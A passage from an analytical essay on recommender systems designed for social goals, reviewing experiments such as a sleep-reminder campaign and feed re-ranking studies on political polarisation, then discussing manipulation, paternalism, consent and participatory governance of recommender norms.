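| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.8% | −1.3% |
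| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

The changes are small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of the feed. But categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

The researchers consider several rival explanations. If the reminders had merely been novel or eye-catching, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the videos themselves. A more serious rival is advertising, since the reminders may have made people want more celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

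videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The first part depends on the recommender and the second on the user. The share played rose in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertisements, users should have become keener on celebrity-related categories in particular. The researchers think the recommender had also become better at picking videos within each category. They concede that the campaign may instead have strengthened people's attachment to the platform in general, although the unchanged use of live streams is evidence against this.

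Other evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The theory predicts the largest effect on people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the recommender's predictions about them should have been least certain. The estimates follow this pattern, with increases of 1.1% and 1.7% in the middle groups and almost no increase in the group that had received the most celebrity content, but the differences are not statistically significant.

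A simpler possibility is that the feeds changed because people were watching later at night. The recommender takes the time of day into account, and night-time feeds may contain more games and fewer books. If the reminders kept people up for some other reason and staying up became a habit, their feeds would shift towards night-time content even if the recommender had learned nothing about their tastes. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than reshape them, but this doesn't rule out a habit of watching at a different hour. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same time of night would help test this. Games also gained more than celebrity videos, which is odd because the recommender supposedly learned most about celebrity videos.

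The experiment gives convincing evidence that the campaign backfired, but weaker evidence of why. The researchers measured only app use, so the experiment does not show whether people slept worse or were unhappier.

### Nudges as training data

A platform that trains its recommender on people's responses to a nudge also changes its later recommendations. Suppose a journey planner offers vouchers for cycling at night and records each ride as a sign that the user likes cycling. After the vouchers end, it will keep suggesting the bicycle to people who only rode for the money. Conversely, if users refuse several suggestions to cycle in winter, the planner may treat the refusals as a sign that they dislike cycling and stop suggesting it in spring. Their recommendations would then no longer serve the social goal.

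Designers can reduce these errors by recording the nudge together with the response, so that the model can distinguish a paid ride from an unpaid one. They can also leave the responses out of the training data. An experiment could show how much this matters by dividing users at random into four groups:

| | Responses used for training | Responses left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Group 1 | Group 2 |
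| No reminder | Group 3 | Group 4 |

In the two groups without reminders, the platform would leave out a comparable sample of ordinary responses. If late-night use rose in group 1 but not in group 2, the recommender's learning would be the cause. If it rose equally in both, the videos themselves must have kept people awake.

Such a test has to continue after the nudge ends. Luo and colleagues recommend long evaluations that cover the whole system, and followed users for about two months. They also point out that learning can spread to the control group, because the recommender pools data from all users. That would make the two groups more alike, so the true effect may be larger than their estimates.

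Luo and colleagues also see a commercial use for the finding. A platform could run campaigns to discover tastes that its recommender has missed. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a campaign for users' well-being. A company that profits from viewing time has little reason to stop a sleep campaign that keeps people watching.

### Encouragement, manipulation and disclosure

Encouragement becomes manipulation when it depends on the user not understanding how it works, regardless of whether the goal is good or too paternalistic. A route planner can recommend cycling and still show that the route has a hill and takes ten minutes longer, so the user can weigh these drawbacks. If it exaggerates the driving time to make cycling look faster, it is manipulating the user, even if the street becomes quieter.

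The energy recommender shows how a true statement can come close to this line. In one example, Starke and colleagues replace the unconvincing overall figure of 13% for solar panels with a message that 55% of experienced users have them. The designer picks this group because its figure is high, and a hurried reader may take that figure for the general norm. Displaying both figures would prevent the misunderstanding but would probably make the message less persuasive.

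The instructions to the language model in the recipe experiment went further. They told it to convince each user to prepare a healthy recipe or avoid an unhealthy one, and included the user's body mass index, hours of sleep and level of depression. The resulting text looks like an explanation but does not describe why the system selected the recipe. In a sample printed by El Majjodi and colleagues, the model recommends the same collard greens for maintaining a healthy weight and for people with "a goal to gain weight". A rationale in Taylor and colleagues' sense would have to give the real reasons and the drawbacks. Using someone's depression to choose the most persuasive wording is also hard to defend unless they have agreed to it, since such wording may work best on the people least able to resist it.

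Explaining why an item is recommended can help people accept it. *An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment* (De Croon, 2025) describes a canteen app with a "why" button that shows users that their nutritional profile accounts for 65% of the recommendation and popularity for only 10%, because popular meals are not always the healthiest. In a trial with 136 employees, the explanations improved people's understanding and gave them a sense of control, even when the healthy options did not fully match their tastes. But 77% had dropped out after seven weeks, so these findings describe the motivated minority who stayed.

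Percentages like these can also give a false impression. If all of today's meals suit someone's nutritional profile equally well, the profile doesn't affect their order, which depends only on past purchases and popularity. Showing what would have come first without the social goal would be more informative. The journey planner could show that the car would normally come first, that the bicycle is first because of the residents' request, and that the city pays for the voucher. Users could then see what they are giving up and for whom, and choose the car with one tap.

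An operator can disclose only what it knows. Viewers of the sleep reminders could easily see what the celebrity wanted them to do, but not that their response might change their feeds. Before the experiment, the platform could not have told them that they would sleep longer for weeks afterward.

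## What happened when real feeds were re-ranked for social goals?

Some researchers have changed much more of people's feeds than the sleep-reminder campaign did, and measured the social outcome itself. Most of their experiments concern affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party rather than disagreement with its policies. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party's voters at 80 and the other party's at 40 has a gap of 40, about the average in the largest re-ranking experiment.

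*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election.

### Five algorithms and a control group

Participants installed a browser extension on a desktop or laptop computer. Whenever they opened a feed, the extension collected the first posts (50 on X and Reddit), sent the text to the researchers' server and displayed the list that came back. The control group's posts made the same trip but returned in the platform's own order, so everyone had the same delay. The extension assigned each participant at random to the control group or to one of five algorithms:

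- **Uprank Bridging** reorders posts and comments by six traits: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also subtracts points for traits such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
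- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of the posts, mainly with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- **Add News** inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The last three came from a public competition. Its announcement, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), put the cost of testing one algorithm at about $50,000. The research team chose the other two, which use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw also paid for part of those tests.

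The first three algorithms are forms of bridging-based ranking, which promotes content that appeals to people across a divide. Ovadya and Thorburn discuss the approach in *Bridging Systems* (2023). X uses a version of it in Community Notes, its system for user-written fact-checks. Ovadya has argued that platforms should make bridging their default, while conceding that it is no "silver bullet".

A system can identify bridging content by its audience or by its wording. Diverse Approval uses the audience. A language model estimates how much each party would approve of a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only the lower score counts, and it must be at least 3. A post with a 5 for Democrats and a 2 for Republicans therefore fails, while a post with a 4 and a 3 passes, although the totals are the same. This is the worst-off rule described earlier, applied to parties instead of individuals. The team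 did not systematically check the model's estimates.

The two Uprank algorithms look at the wording. The second one uses the formula

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating and similar traits. Suppose a heartfelt comment that also attacks opponents gets 0.6 for bridging and 0.4 for each of the other two. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. A drier comment with 0.4 for bridging and no negative traits scores 0.4. Uprank Bridging would put the heartfelt comment first, and the version that penalises toxicity would put the drier one first.

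### A small fall in hostility

Participants answered a survey when they joined, another just before the election and a third just before the inauguration in January. The researchers compared the changes in the treated groups with those in the control group. Their polarisation index combines the thermometer gap with a question about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. The user experience index includes whether people had learned something useful or seen content they considered bad for the world. Effects are in standard deviations, and bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

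| | Polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** |
| All five pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** |

Only two algorithms significantly reduced polarisation on their own, and the experiment was too small to show whether they work better than the other three. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or news knowledge, even for Add News, which was designed to improve news knowledge.

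A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile of polarisation. The gap between the parties on the thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would reverse two and a half years of growth. Taken alone, though, the thermometer result is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level.

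About half of the reduction in polarisation seems to come from participants feeling less warm towards their own party. By this measure, someone who came to dislike both parties equally would count as less polarised. But participants' trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that the algorithms did not simply make them dislike everyone more.

The pooled result could also be due to chance. The researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes, and ten independent tests of a treatment with no effect would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. The p-value for polarisation is about 0.02, while a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005. In the result's favour, four of the five algorithms were designed specifically to address polarisation, and all five estimates point the same way. But this agreement is weaker evidence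 than five independent comparisons would give, because all five groups were compared with the same control group.

Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* goes too far in taking the agreement as a sign that most alternatives to the platforms' current algorithms would be an improvement, because researchers had designed or selected all five alternatives for their likely social benefits.

### Was engagement sacrificed?

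The full title of the paper promises less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". The extension recorded how many minutes a day participants actively spent on each platform:

| | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average use | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** | −0.06 |
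| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 | **−0.30** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Add News | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| All five pooled | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** | −0.19 |

(The last column does not equal the sum of the others, and Stray and colleagues do not explain why.)

Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. He speculates that X had become so infuriating that its users found the new feeds a respite. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says the team does not know why X differed. The team argues that nobody can assume every platform has already found the best balance between business and society. The increase on X supports this. But average time on Facebook fell by about 7%, and X's gain doesn't compensate for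 that, since different companies own the two platforms.

The registered research plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), named total time on the three platforms as a main measure of engagement. That total fell by 0.19 minutes, or 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.40 minutes to a gain of 0.03, so the data are compatible with no loss and with a loss of almost 5%. Significance also depends on how long people had to keep the extension to be included. The main analysis required at least a week, and the loss was significant with a minimum of two days but not with a minimum of two weeks.

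The pooled figures for time also seem to describe only two of the five algorithms. They match a separate estimate for the two Uprank algorithms to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, whereas a simple average of all five would put the increase on X at 0.13 minutes instead of 0.32. This is probably because the Uprank algorithms started in early September and the others in October. The statistical model compares people who joined on the same date and are equally far into their treatment, but it assigns the September start to the control group, so the three later algorithms have almost no comparison group. The pooled polarisation figure comes from a different model and is close to the average of all five algorithms.

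This matters most for Diverse Approval, whose effect hardly shows in the headline numbers. It cut time on X by about a sixth and had no significant effect on polarisation, although it follows the original idea of bridging more closely than the others. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic best supports the paper's title. It reduced polarisation while total time and user experience hardly changed, although time on Facebook would still have fallen by 7%.

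The loss in time spent also differed by party. Republicans and people leaning Republican spent 0.69 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms, while the total hardly changed for Democrats and people leaning Democratic, who made up 62% of the sample. If the two groups had been the same size, the average loss would have been about 0.33 minutes a day, or 4%.

None of these figures includes phone use. A participant who stopped using Facebook on a computer may have opened it on a phone instead, where the original ranking still applied.

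### Would a full deployment do more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, partly because they could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised users also tend to share less polarising posts, so the benefits could spread. And if constructive posts reached more people, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write them.

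The argument about phones is the strongest. People qualified for the study if they did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so many of them probably saw a lot of unaltered posts on their phones. If someone does half of their scrolling on a phone and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, re-ranking feeds on both devices would double the effect to about 3 points. The argument about creators is uncertain because they might write more thoughtful posts, or they might learn which phrases a classifier wrongly labels as compassionate. An experiment that changes feeds for a few thousand scattered users cannot test how creators would respond.

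Recruitment and dropout also make the study's results harder to generalise. More than 250,000 people started the recruitment survey, and fewer than 4% ended up in the sample. Only 3,739 participants (40%) answered the final survey, after three to four months of treatment. Dropout was similar in all groups, so comparing them is still fair, but users who dropped out may respond differently from those who stayed.

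The surplus of Democrats among participants is less of a problem for the polarisation results than for the results on time, because the effect on polarisation was similar for Democrats (−0.026) and everyone else (−0.032). The role of X is less clear. Among participants who had not used X before the treatment, polarisation fell by only 0.015, which was not significant. When those who had used it for up to five minutes a week were included, the reduction was back up to 0.027.

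The researchers did not survey participants after removing the extension, so nobody knows whether the change in attitudes would outlast the algorithm. The project's account nevertheless calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. A platform can leave an algorithm running for years, which is an advantage over one-off measures such as watching a video or talking to an opponent. Those measures reduce polarisation by 5.4 points on average, but the effect wears off.

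Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for creating feeds on Bluesky and related apps. These feeds would show how such algorithms perform in daily use, including on phones. But people will choose whether to use them, and those who do may already dislike political conflict.

### Removing hostile posts

The extension builds on a study by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. They re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in the summer of 2024, after three days without changes. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About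 a tenth of what participants normally saw was hostile by this definition.

In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them. At the end of the week, these people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did. In a parallel experiment, people saw 23% more hostile posts and ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Because the two effects were in opposite directions, the cause was probably the posts and not a side effect of altering the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

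Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with these 2.1 degrees and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include people's cooler feelings about their own party.

Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, against 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. These rates are 16% and 38% lower, which would matter a great deal to a platform if the differences were real, but the study had too few participants to tell. The researchers still conclude that any effect would be small.

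### Switching the algorithm off

Academics working with Meta ran the best-known earlier experiments during the 2020 election. They showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order. In related studies, they removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources or took out political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, although the chronological feed lowered engagement.

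The project attributes the contrast to the algorithms tested. In its view, the Meta studies tested removing a commercial goal, while the later experiments tested adding a social one. A chronological feed stops favouring posts that provoke reactions, but it doesn't favour civil ones, and it gives more space to people who post often. Someone who sees fewer posts from their own side may also see more from the other side's angriest members.

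Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation. In summer 2023 they paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on their opinions.

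This is probably because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. People who leave the algorithm keep following the accounts they found through it, so their chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts. The Meta studies may have found no effect because they began after years of such exposure. However, the two groups on X were different. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, which users had to choose deliberately, and people who make that choice may react differently to an algorithm.

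Affective polarisation did not change, so a platform that monitored only polarisation would have missed a shift in its users' political views. The study also suggests why Add News might matter on X. The algorithmic feed there contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one and 27% more from political activists, and Add News restored some of the missing news.

### Feeds that people liked and that misled them

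These field experiments compare real feeds, in which thousands of things differ. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, built a miniature platform to isolate the ranking rule, and published a fuller version in 2026. First, 497 Americans voted up or down on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 995 others stated their beliefs on each topic, read three posts about it and stated their beliefs again. The rule for choosing the three posts varied:

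| Rule | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most votes, up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Most even split of upvotes between liberals and conservatives |
| Intelligence-based | Upvoted by the other side and passed over by the reader's own |

The intelligence-based rule is meant to show people good arguments that their own side overlooks. For three topics that were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, the researchers measured whether people's beliefs moved closer together. The other three topics were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, so the researchers could later check how accurate people had been.

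Personalised engagement, the ranking rule most like those used by commercial platforms, did worst on both counts. But readers rated its posts the most insightful of any feed and gave them the most upvotes.

The experiment supports bridging as a replacement for personalised engagement, but not as an improvement on choosing posts at random. The researchers drew thousands of random groups of 100 people from each condition and compared how far their beliefs had converged. Bridging groups converged more than those with personalised engagement 65% of the time, but more than groups with randomly chosen posts only 35% of the time.

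According to the University of Copenhagen press release *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, the intelligence-based rule improved accuracy compared with both random and engagement-based ranking, but the engagement comparison holds only for personalised engagement. Groups using the intelligence-based rule were collectively more accurate than those using the plain engagement rule only 17% of the time, even though readers found the plain engagement feed the least civil and most emotional. In this experiment, the damage seems to come more from showing people what their own side likes than from rewarding engagement itself.

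However, accuracy is based on only three predictions, so a rule would appear to improve it if it happened to push people towards the right answer on one of them. The random groups also overlap heavily, because each condition had only about 200 people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) acknowledges that the effects varied greatly by topic and that the algorithms were highly simplified.

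### Satisfaction, revenue and social outcomes

In Burton and colleagues' study, readers were most satisfied with the feed that served them worst. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Add News reduced polarisation but worsened users' experience. Both results suggest that users might reject an algorithm that benefits society if a platform let them vote on it. But the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm reduced polarisation about as much as Add News without a significant loss of satisfaction. It only reordered posts from the user's own feed, whereas Add News and Challenging Stereotypes inserted posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues also could not refine their algorithms through user testing, as a company would.

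The commercial effects are harder to judge because none of these experiments measured revenue. Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by engagement because it keeps users coming back. In companies' own experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds remain more active in the long run than people with chronological ones. A platform might therefore accept a small drop in time spent now, but not a higher chance that users leave. Lorenz-Spreen similarly says in the Max Planck release that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform".

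Some minutes of use are also worth more to a platform than others. Moehring, in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, notes that managers have to weigh engagement against the quality of content, partly because advertisers don't want their brands next to offensive posts. Suppose a calmer feed reduces the time users spend on a platform by 2%, but advertisers pay 3% more for each minute. Revenue would rise by about 1%. If advertisers paid no more, revenue would fall by 2%, and the platform would have to decide whether a 1.5-point change on a feeling thermometer is worth the loss. Only the platforms have the field data on advertising prices that would help settle this.

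Even a precise answer for social media would not carry over to other recommenders. Re-ranking a feed works largely because people don't notice what is missing. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw 158 posts a day on average, and about three-quarters of all participants noticed no effect on their experience. A traveller chooses among a handful of transport options and already knows there is a car outside, so moving the car from first to second place does not hide it.

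Accepting the recommendation also takes more of the user's time or money. Reading a different free post takes a few seconds, while cycling may take ten extra minutes and a greener product may cost ten extra euros. Minutes of use would be a poor measure of commercial success for a shop, which earns money from sales, or for a route planner, whose users want to spend as little time on it as possible.

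The social outcomes also differ in whom they affect and how researchers can measure them. Polarisation is an attitude of the users themselves, so researchers can assign individuals at random and survey them a few months later. A quieter street benefits residents who may never open the planner. A health recommender does affect its own users, but a feeling-thermometer question cannot detect lower blood pressure, so researchers would need medical measurements from people who followed the advice for months.

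## Who may decide which norms a recommender serves?

The people in the re-ranking experiments had at least chosen to install a browser extension. If a platform adopted one of those algorithms for everyone, users would get a feed meant to make them less hostile to the other party, whether or not they had asked for it. Even if the algorithm worked well, they could still ask who had the right to introduce it.

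### The candidates

Users have the most obvious claim to decide, because they come to a recommender for help with their own choices and know things about their lives that no log contains. A nurse who drives home at 23:00 after a twelve-hour shift has a good reason not to cycle, and the journey planner probably has no record of it. But the nurse does not sleep beside the road, so drivers alone are poor judges of how much quiet is worth.

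Residents have a claim to decide because they live with the harm and are often the only people who know how bad it is. However, they may overlook the harm they pass on to others, as when one district pushes its traffic into the next.

The platform's operator builds and pays for the system, knows what is technically possible, and can lose customers who dislike its choices, but it also has a financial interest in the outcome. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* leaves the operator out of its list of stakeholders because the operator already has the final say over the system.

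Newspaper editors have a professional duty to judge what matters, and readers who dislike a paper's editorial stance can buy another. Editors therefore have a good claim to choose the norms for their own front page, but not for a social network full of other people's posts.

Legislators can compel unwilling companies to cooperate, and where elections are free, drivers and residents can both vote those legislators out. But laws change slowly, and a majority can use them against a minority. A government can also use a recommender to stay in power.

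None of these claims covers every norm. A newspaper can reasonably decide by itself to recommend more foreign news. The more a norm burdens people who never agreed to it, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to an authority those people can hold to account.

### When a norm is unjust or disputed

A norm can exist without being good. Suppose landlords in a town have long avoided tenants from one ethnic group. A housing recommender that followed this norm would send those applicants elsewhere, and its operator could describe this as respect for local custom. The norm record described earlier, which lists addressees, beneficiaries and exceptions, could represent the landlords' rule as easily as the rule about quiet nights.

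The operator should refuse to apply the landlords' norm even if every landlord supports it, because the norm is illegal in many countries and the people it harms had no part in making it. A legal check alone would not be enough, since the higher rule that a norm is checked against can itself be unjust or invalid. The British data rules in the earlier example complied with a European directive that a court later annulled.

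Reasonable people can also disagree about a norm, as the borough of Leonia and the state of New Jersey did over the street closures. A journey planner could not settle that dispute, but it could have ranked the side streets lower without removing them and told drivers about both the borough's fine and the state's objection. A soft constraint, with the reason shown to users, is a sensible default for a disputed norm because users can still decide for themselves.

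This default favours the norm's opponents, though, because it gives them most of what they want. If the norm keeps lorries away from a school gate, waiting for everyone to agree leaves children at risk. In that case, the planner should apply the stricter rule until somebody with authority resolves the dispute.

### The paternalism objection

Even a just and undisputed norm may not justify steering a particular user. Fabbri (2023) writes in *Social Influence for Societal Interest* that recommenders designed for the social good could seem paternalistic because they put "the designer's ethical evaluations above the user's interest".

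The objection applies even if the designer has good values. The planner puts the bicycle first for the nurse because its designer decided that residents' sleep matters more than a tired person's comfort. The nurse may have considered the residents too and, with better information, reached a different conclusion. A friend who suggested cycling could listen to the nurse's reasons and withdraw the advice. Thousands of people get the planner's advice without being asked for their reasons, and they may not be shown what it would otherwise have recommended. If the designer is wrong, the same mistake affects all of them, and they cannot vote the designer out.

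Even a designer who turns out to be right has made a decision that belonged to the user. Fabbri adds that such a policy could restrict users even more than ordinary recommendations do, because it shows them predetermined content unrelated to their preferences.

### Engagement ranking also contains values

One reply is that users never had a neutral recommender to begin with. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, prints a simplified version of the formula that a social media platform might use to score a post:

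value = *P*(like) + 3 × *P*(comment) + 10 × *P*(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × *P*(fake account) − 7 × *P*(low-quality news) − 10 × *P*(clickbait)

Here *P* is the predicted probability of each event. Somebody decided that a share is worth ten likes and that low-quality news deserves a penalty. With invented probabilities for two posts that differ only in likes and shares, the weight on shares determines which one the user sees first:

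| | *P*(like) | *P*(comment) | *P*(share) | Score if a share counts 10 | Score if a share counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **1.40** | 0.70 |
| Useful post | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | **0.86** |

The user's tastes are the same in both cases, so the designer's judgement has already displaced the user's to some extent.

Brown also argues that engagement ranking can work against what users want for themselves. He or she draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to keep scrolling, and second-order desires, such as wishing one didn't want to. Brown contends that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that is poor evidence of them. A planner that suggested cycling to someone trying to drive less would be helping that person.

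This reply shows that every ranking needs some judgement about what matters, but not that the designer of a norm-aware recommender should make it. A user could accept everything Brown says about the formula and still ask to set the weights personally. The appeal to second-order desires also covers only the norms that users endorse. Some drivers don't want to care more about the residents, and a designer who assumes otherwise is again guessing what they want. Brown advises making recommenders controllable and explainable, which would give the decision back to users.

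### Consent and opt-outs

Fabbri responds to the objection by proposing that recommenders ask their users. The proposal draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of tolerant paternalism, in which a designer may make users face a choice but may not steer them towards one answer. A recommender could ask about the content it is going to show, or about the categories it uses. The journey planner might ask at first use whether night routes should avoid residential streets. Users who said yes would have little reason to complain that the designer had overruled them. Fabbri argues that companies would benefit too, since they would learn about people's preferences more directly from the answers than from clicks.

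Consent works less well when people don't think about the question. As with privacy settings, many users keep the default, so an unused opt-out is weak evidence of agreement. Requiring users to answer avoids relying on a default, but they would probably answer a long series of questions carelessly.

An opt-out also protects only the user. If 60 of 100 night drivers opt out, 60 cars still pass the bedrooms of residents who have no such choice. Fabbri's framework suits a news reader who wants to know how an article was chosen, but it offers little to third parties, because their protection would depend on the goodwill of the people disturbing them.

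### Harm to other people

A different reply starts from the residents' interests. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person to prevent harm to others, but not merely for that person's own good. On this view, a planner that discourages night driving is easier to defend than a recipe site that pushes salads or a video app that tells adults to go to bed, because the nurse's journey affects residents who have their own claim to be left in peace.

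The principle is difficult to apply because almost any choice affects somebody else. An unhealthy diet can raise the cost of public health care, and a one-sided news diet can make someone a worse-informed voter. If such indirect effects were enough, the principle would permit nearly everything it was meant to rule out. But ignoring small effects would also be a mistake. In the example of the two roads, delays of a few seconds per driver added up to half an hour.

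The fact that something harms others also doesn't determine who may prevent it or by what means. Residents kept awake by through traffic have a good case for a law against it, with exceptions and a right of appeal. Their case doesn't by itself justify a private company ranking driving lower without telling users. The case for a hidden intervention is even weaker when the evidence of harm is poor or when an open explanation would work nearly as well.

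A designer can use the first of the three replies to reject the idea of a value-free default, and the second to support norms that users accept for themselves. Imposing a norm on unwilling users to protect third parties requires the third reply, as well as some legitimate way of deciding what counts as harm and how much weight to give it.

### Writing down the reasons

One modest approach is to make designers justify their choices. Michiels and colleagues describe normative thinking as identifying the values relevant to a system, deciding how its recommendations should express them, examining where they conflict, and justifying which should take priority.

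For a city's journey planner, the resulting claim might read: "After 22:00 we rank cycling above driving on residential streets, because residents' sleep matters more than ten minutes of travel time. This does not apply to people who cannot cycle or who are returning from a night shift." A journey planner for a rural district without street lighting would need a different claim.

When a claim is written down, critics can challenge it, for example by asking why ten minutes is the right figure or who checks the exceptions. But a designer could write an excellent justification alone, so the procedure improves the reasons for a norm without giving anyone else a share in the decision.

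### Whose values get onto the list?

Who takes part affects which norms are chosen. In Project HERMES, businesses stressed organisational goals, outside stakeholders stressed well-being, and developers preferred values they could implement. A team of developers working alone might therefore build a system that is accurate and explainable but neglects people's well-being, because well-being is harder to measure.

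KInIT describes how the project tried to correct for this. The team sorted groups by how strongly the recommender affected their values and how much influence they had over its design, then gave priority in the workshops to those that were strongly affected but had little influence. Each group's scores produced a top-ten list, and participants discussed scenarios in which the values conflicted. For the night-noise norm, this method would put the residents ahead of the app's investors.

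However, the participants had less power than if they had written the list of values themselves, because they chose from 31 that the project had adapted from *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The paper's authors started with four earlier compilations and expanded them with the help of a workshop for about 40 people from academia, civil society, industry and the media. Of the 29 workshop participants who stated their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost all were based in the United States. The authors expected this bias and added ideas from elsewhere, including African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds between people, but they say that the list is not universal.

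### Designing with the people affected

Ekstrand and colleagues want those people to share control over the whole design. They distinguish four levels of participation:

- **Consultation**: designers informally ask people for their opinions.
- **Involvement**: people have more substantial opportunities to contribute to decisions.
- **Participation**: people guide the design process and may set its agenda.
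- **Co-production**: people have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes.

Co-production comes from Scandinavian projects that helped trade unions influence the technology in their members' workplaces. For recommenders, it would mean that residents, drivers and engineers jointly decide which data the planner uses, what it optimises, how to evaluate it and whether it is fit to launch. They would first ask whether a recommender is the right solution, since the residents might prefer an alternative such as speed bumps.

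Designers would still contribute expertise, for instance by warning that a proposed rule would send all the traffic past a hospital, but they would no longer make the final decision. Ekstrand and colleagues hypothesize that people will trust a system more if they or their community helped create it.

Critics say many existing participatory design projects amount to a single workshop or focus group about something the designers have already made, and some call this "participation-washing". Participation is also difficult because fairness measures are hard to follow, even for experts. A borrower on a lending site cannot tell from one list of recommendations, or even from many lists shown to one lender, whether the site treats borrowers fairly overall. Ekstrand and colleagues call for evaluation methods that people without technical training can use.

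Conflicts between participants are harder to resolve. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest arranging goals in a hierarchy, as long as the participants create it themselves. But if residents and drivers each rank their own interest first, they still need a way to decide. A company that owns the data and computers can also walk away if the result threatens its profits. Ekstrand and colleagues accept that the approach will probably have to start with small systems, and that much of the work of adapting it to recommenders remains.

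### Voting on the goals

When thousands of people are affected, a vote is more practical than a workshop. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* proposes collective decisions at every stage of development, including whether to build a system, what data it uses, and whether it is good enough to launch. It matches each stage to a type of voting problem that theorists have already studied.

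In SCRUF-D, domain experts decide which goals get an agent before any voting begins. Stakeholders could make that decision instead. If a lending site had room for five agents and people proposed twenty, it could use a multi-winner voting rule, which selects a fixed number of options. A proportional rule would let a group with a fifth of the voters secure about one of the five agents, whereas under simple majority voting a group with just over half the votes could choose all five.

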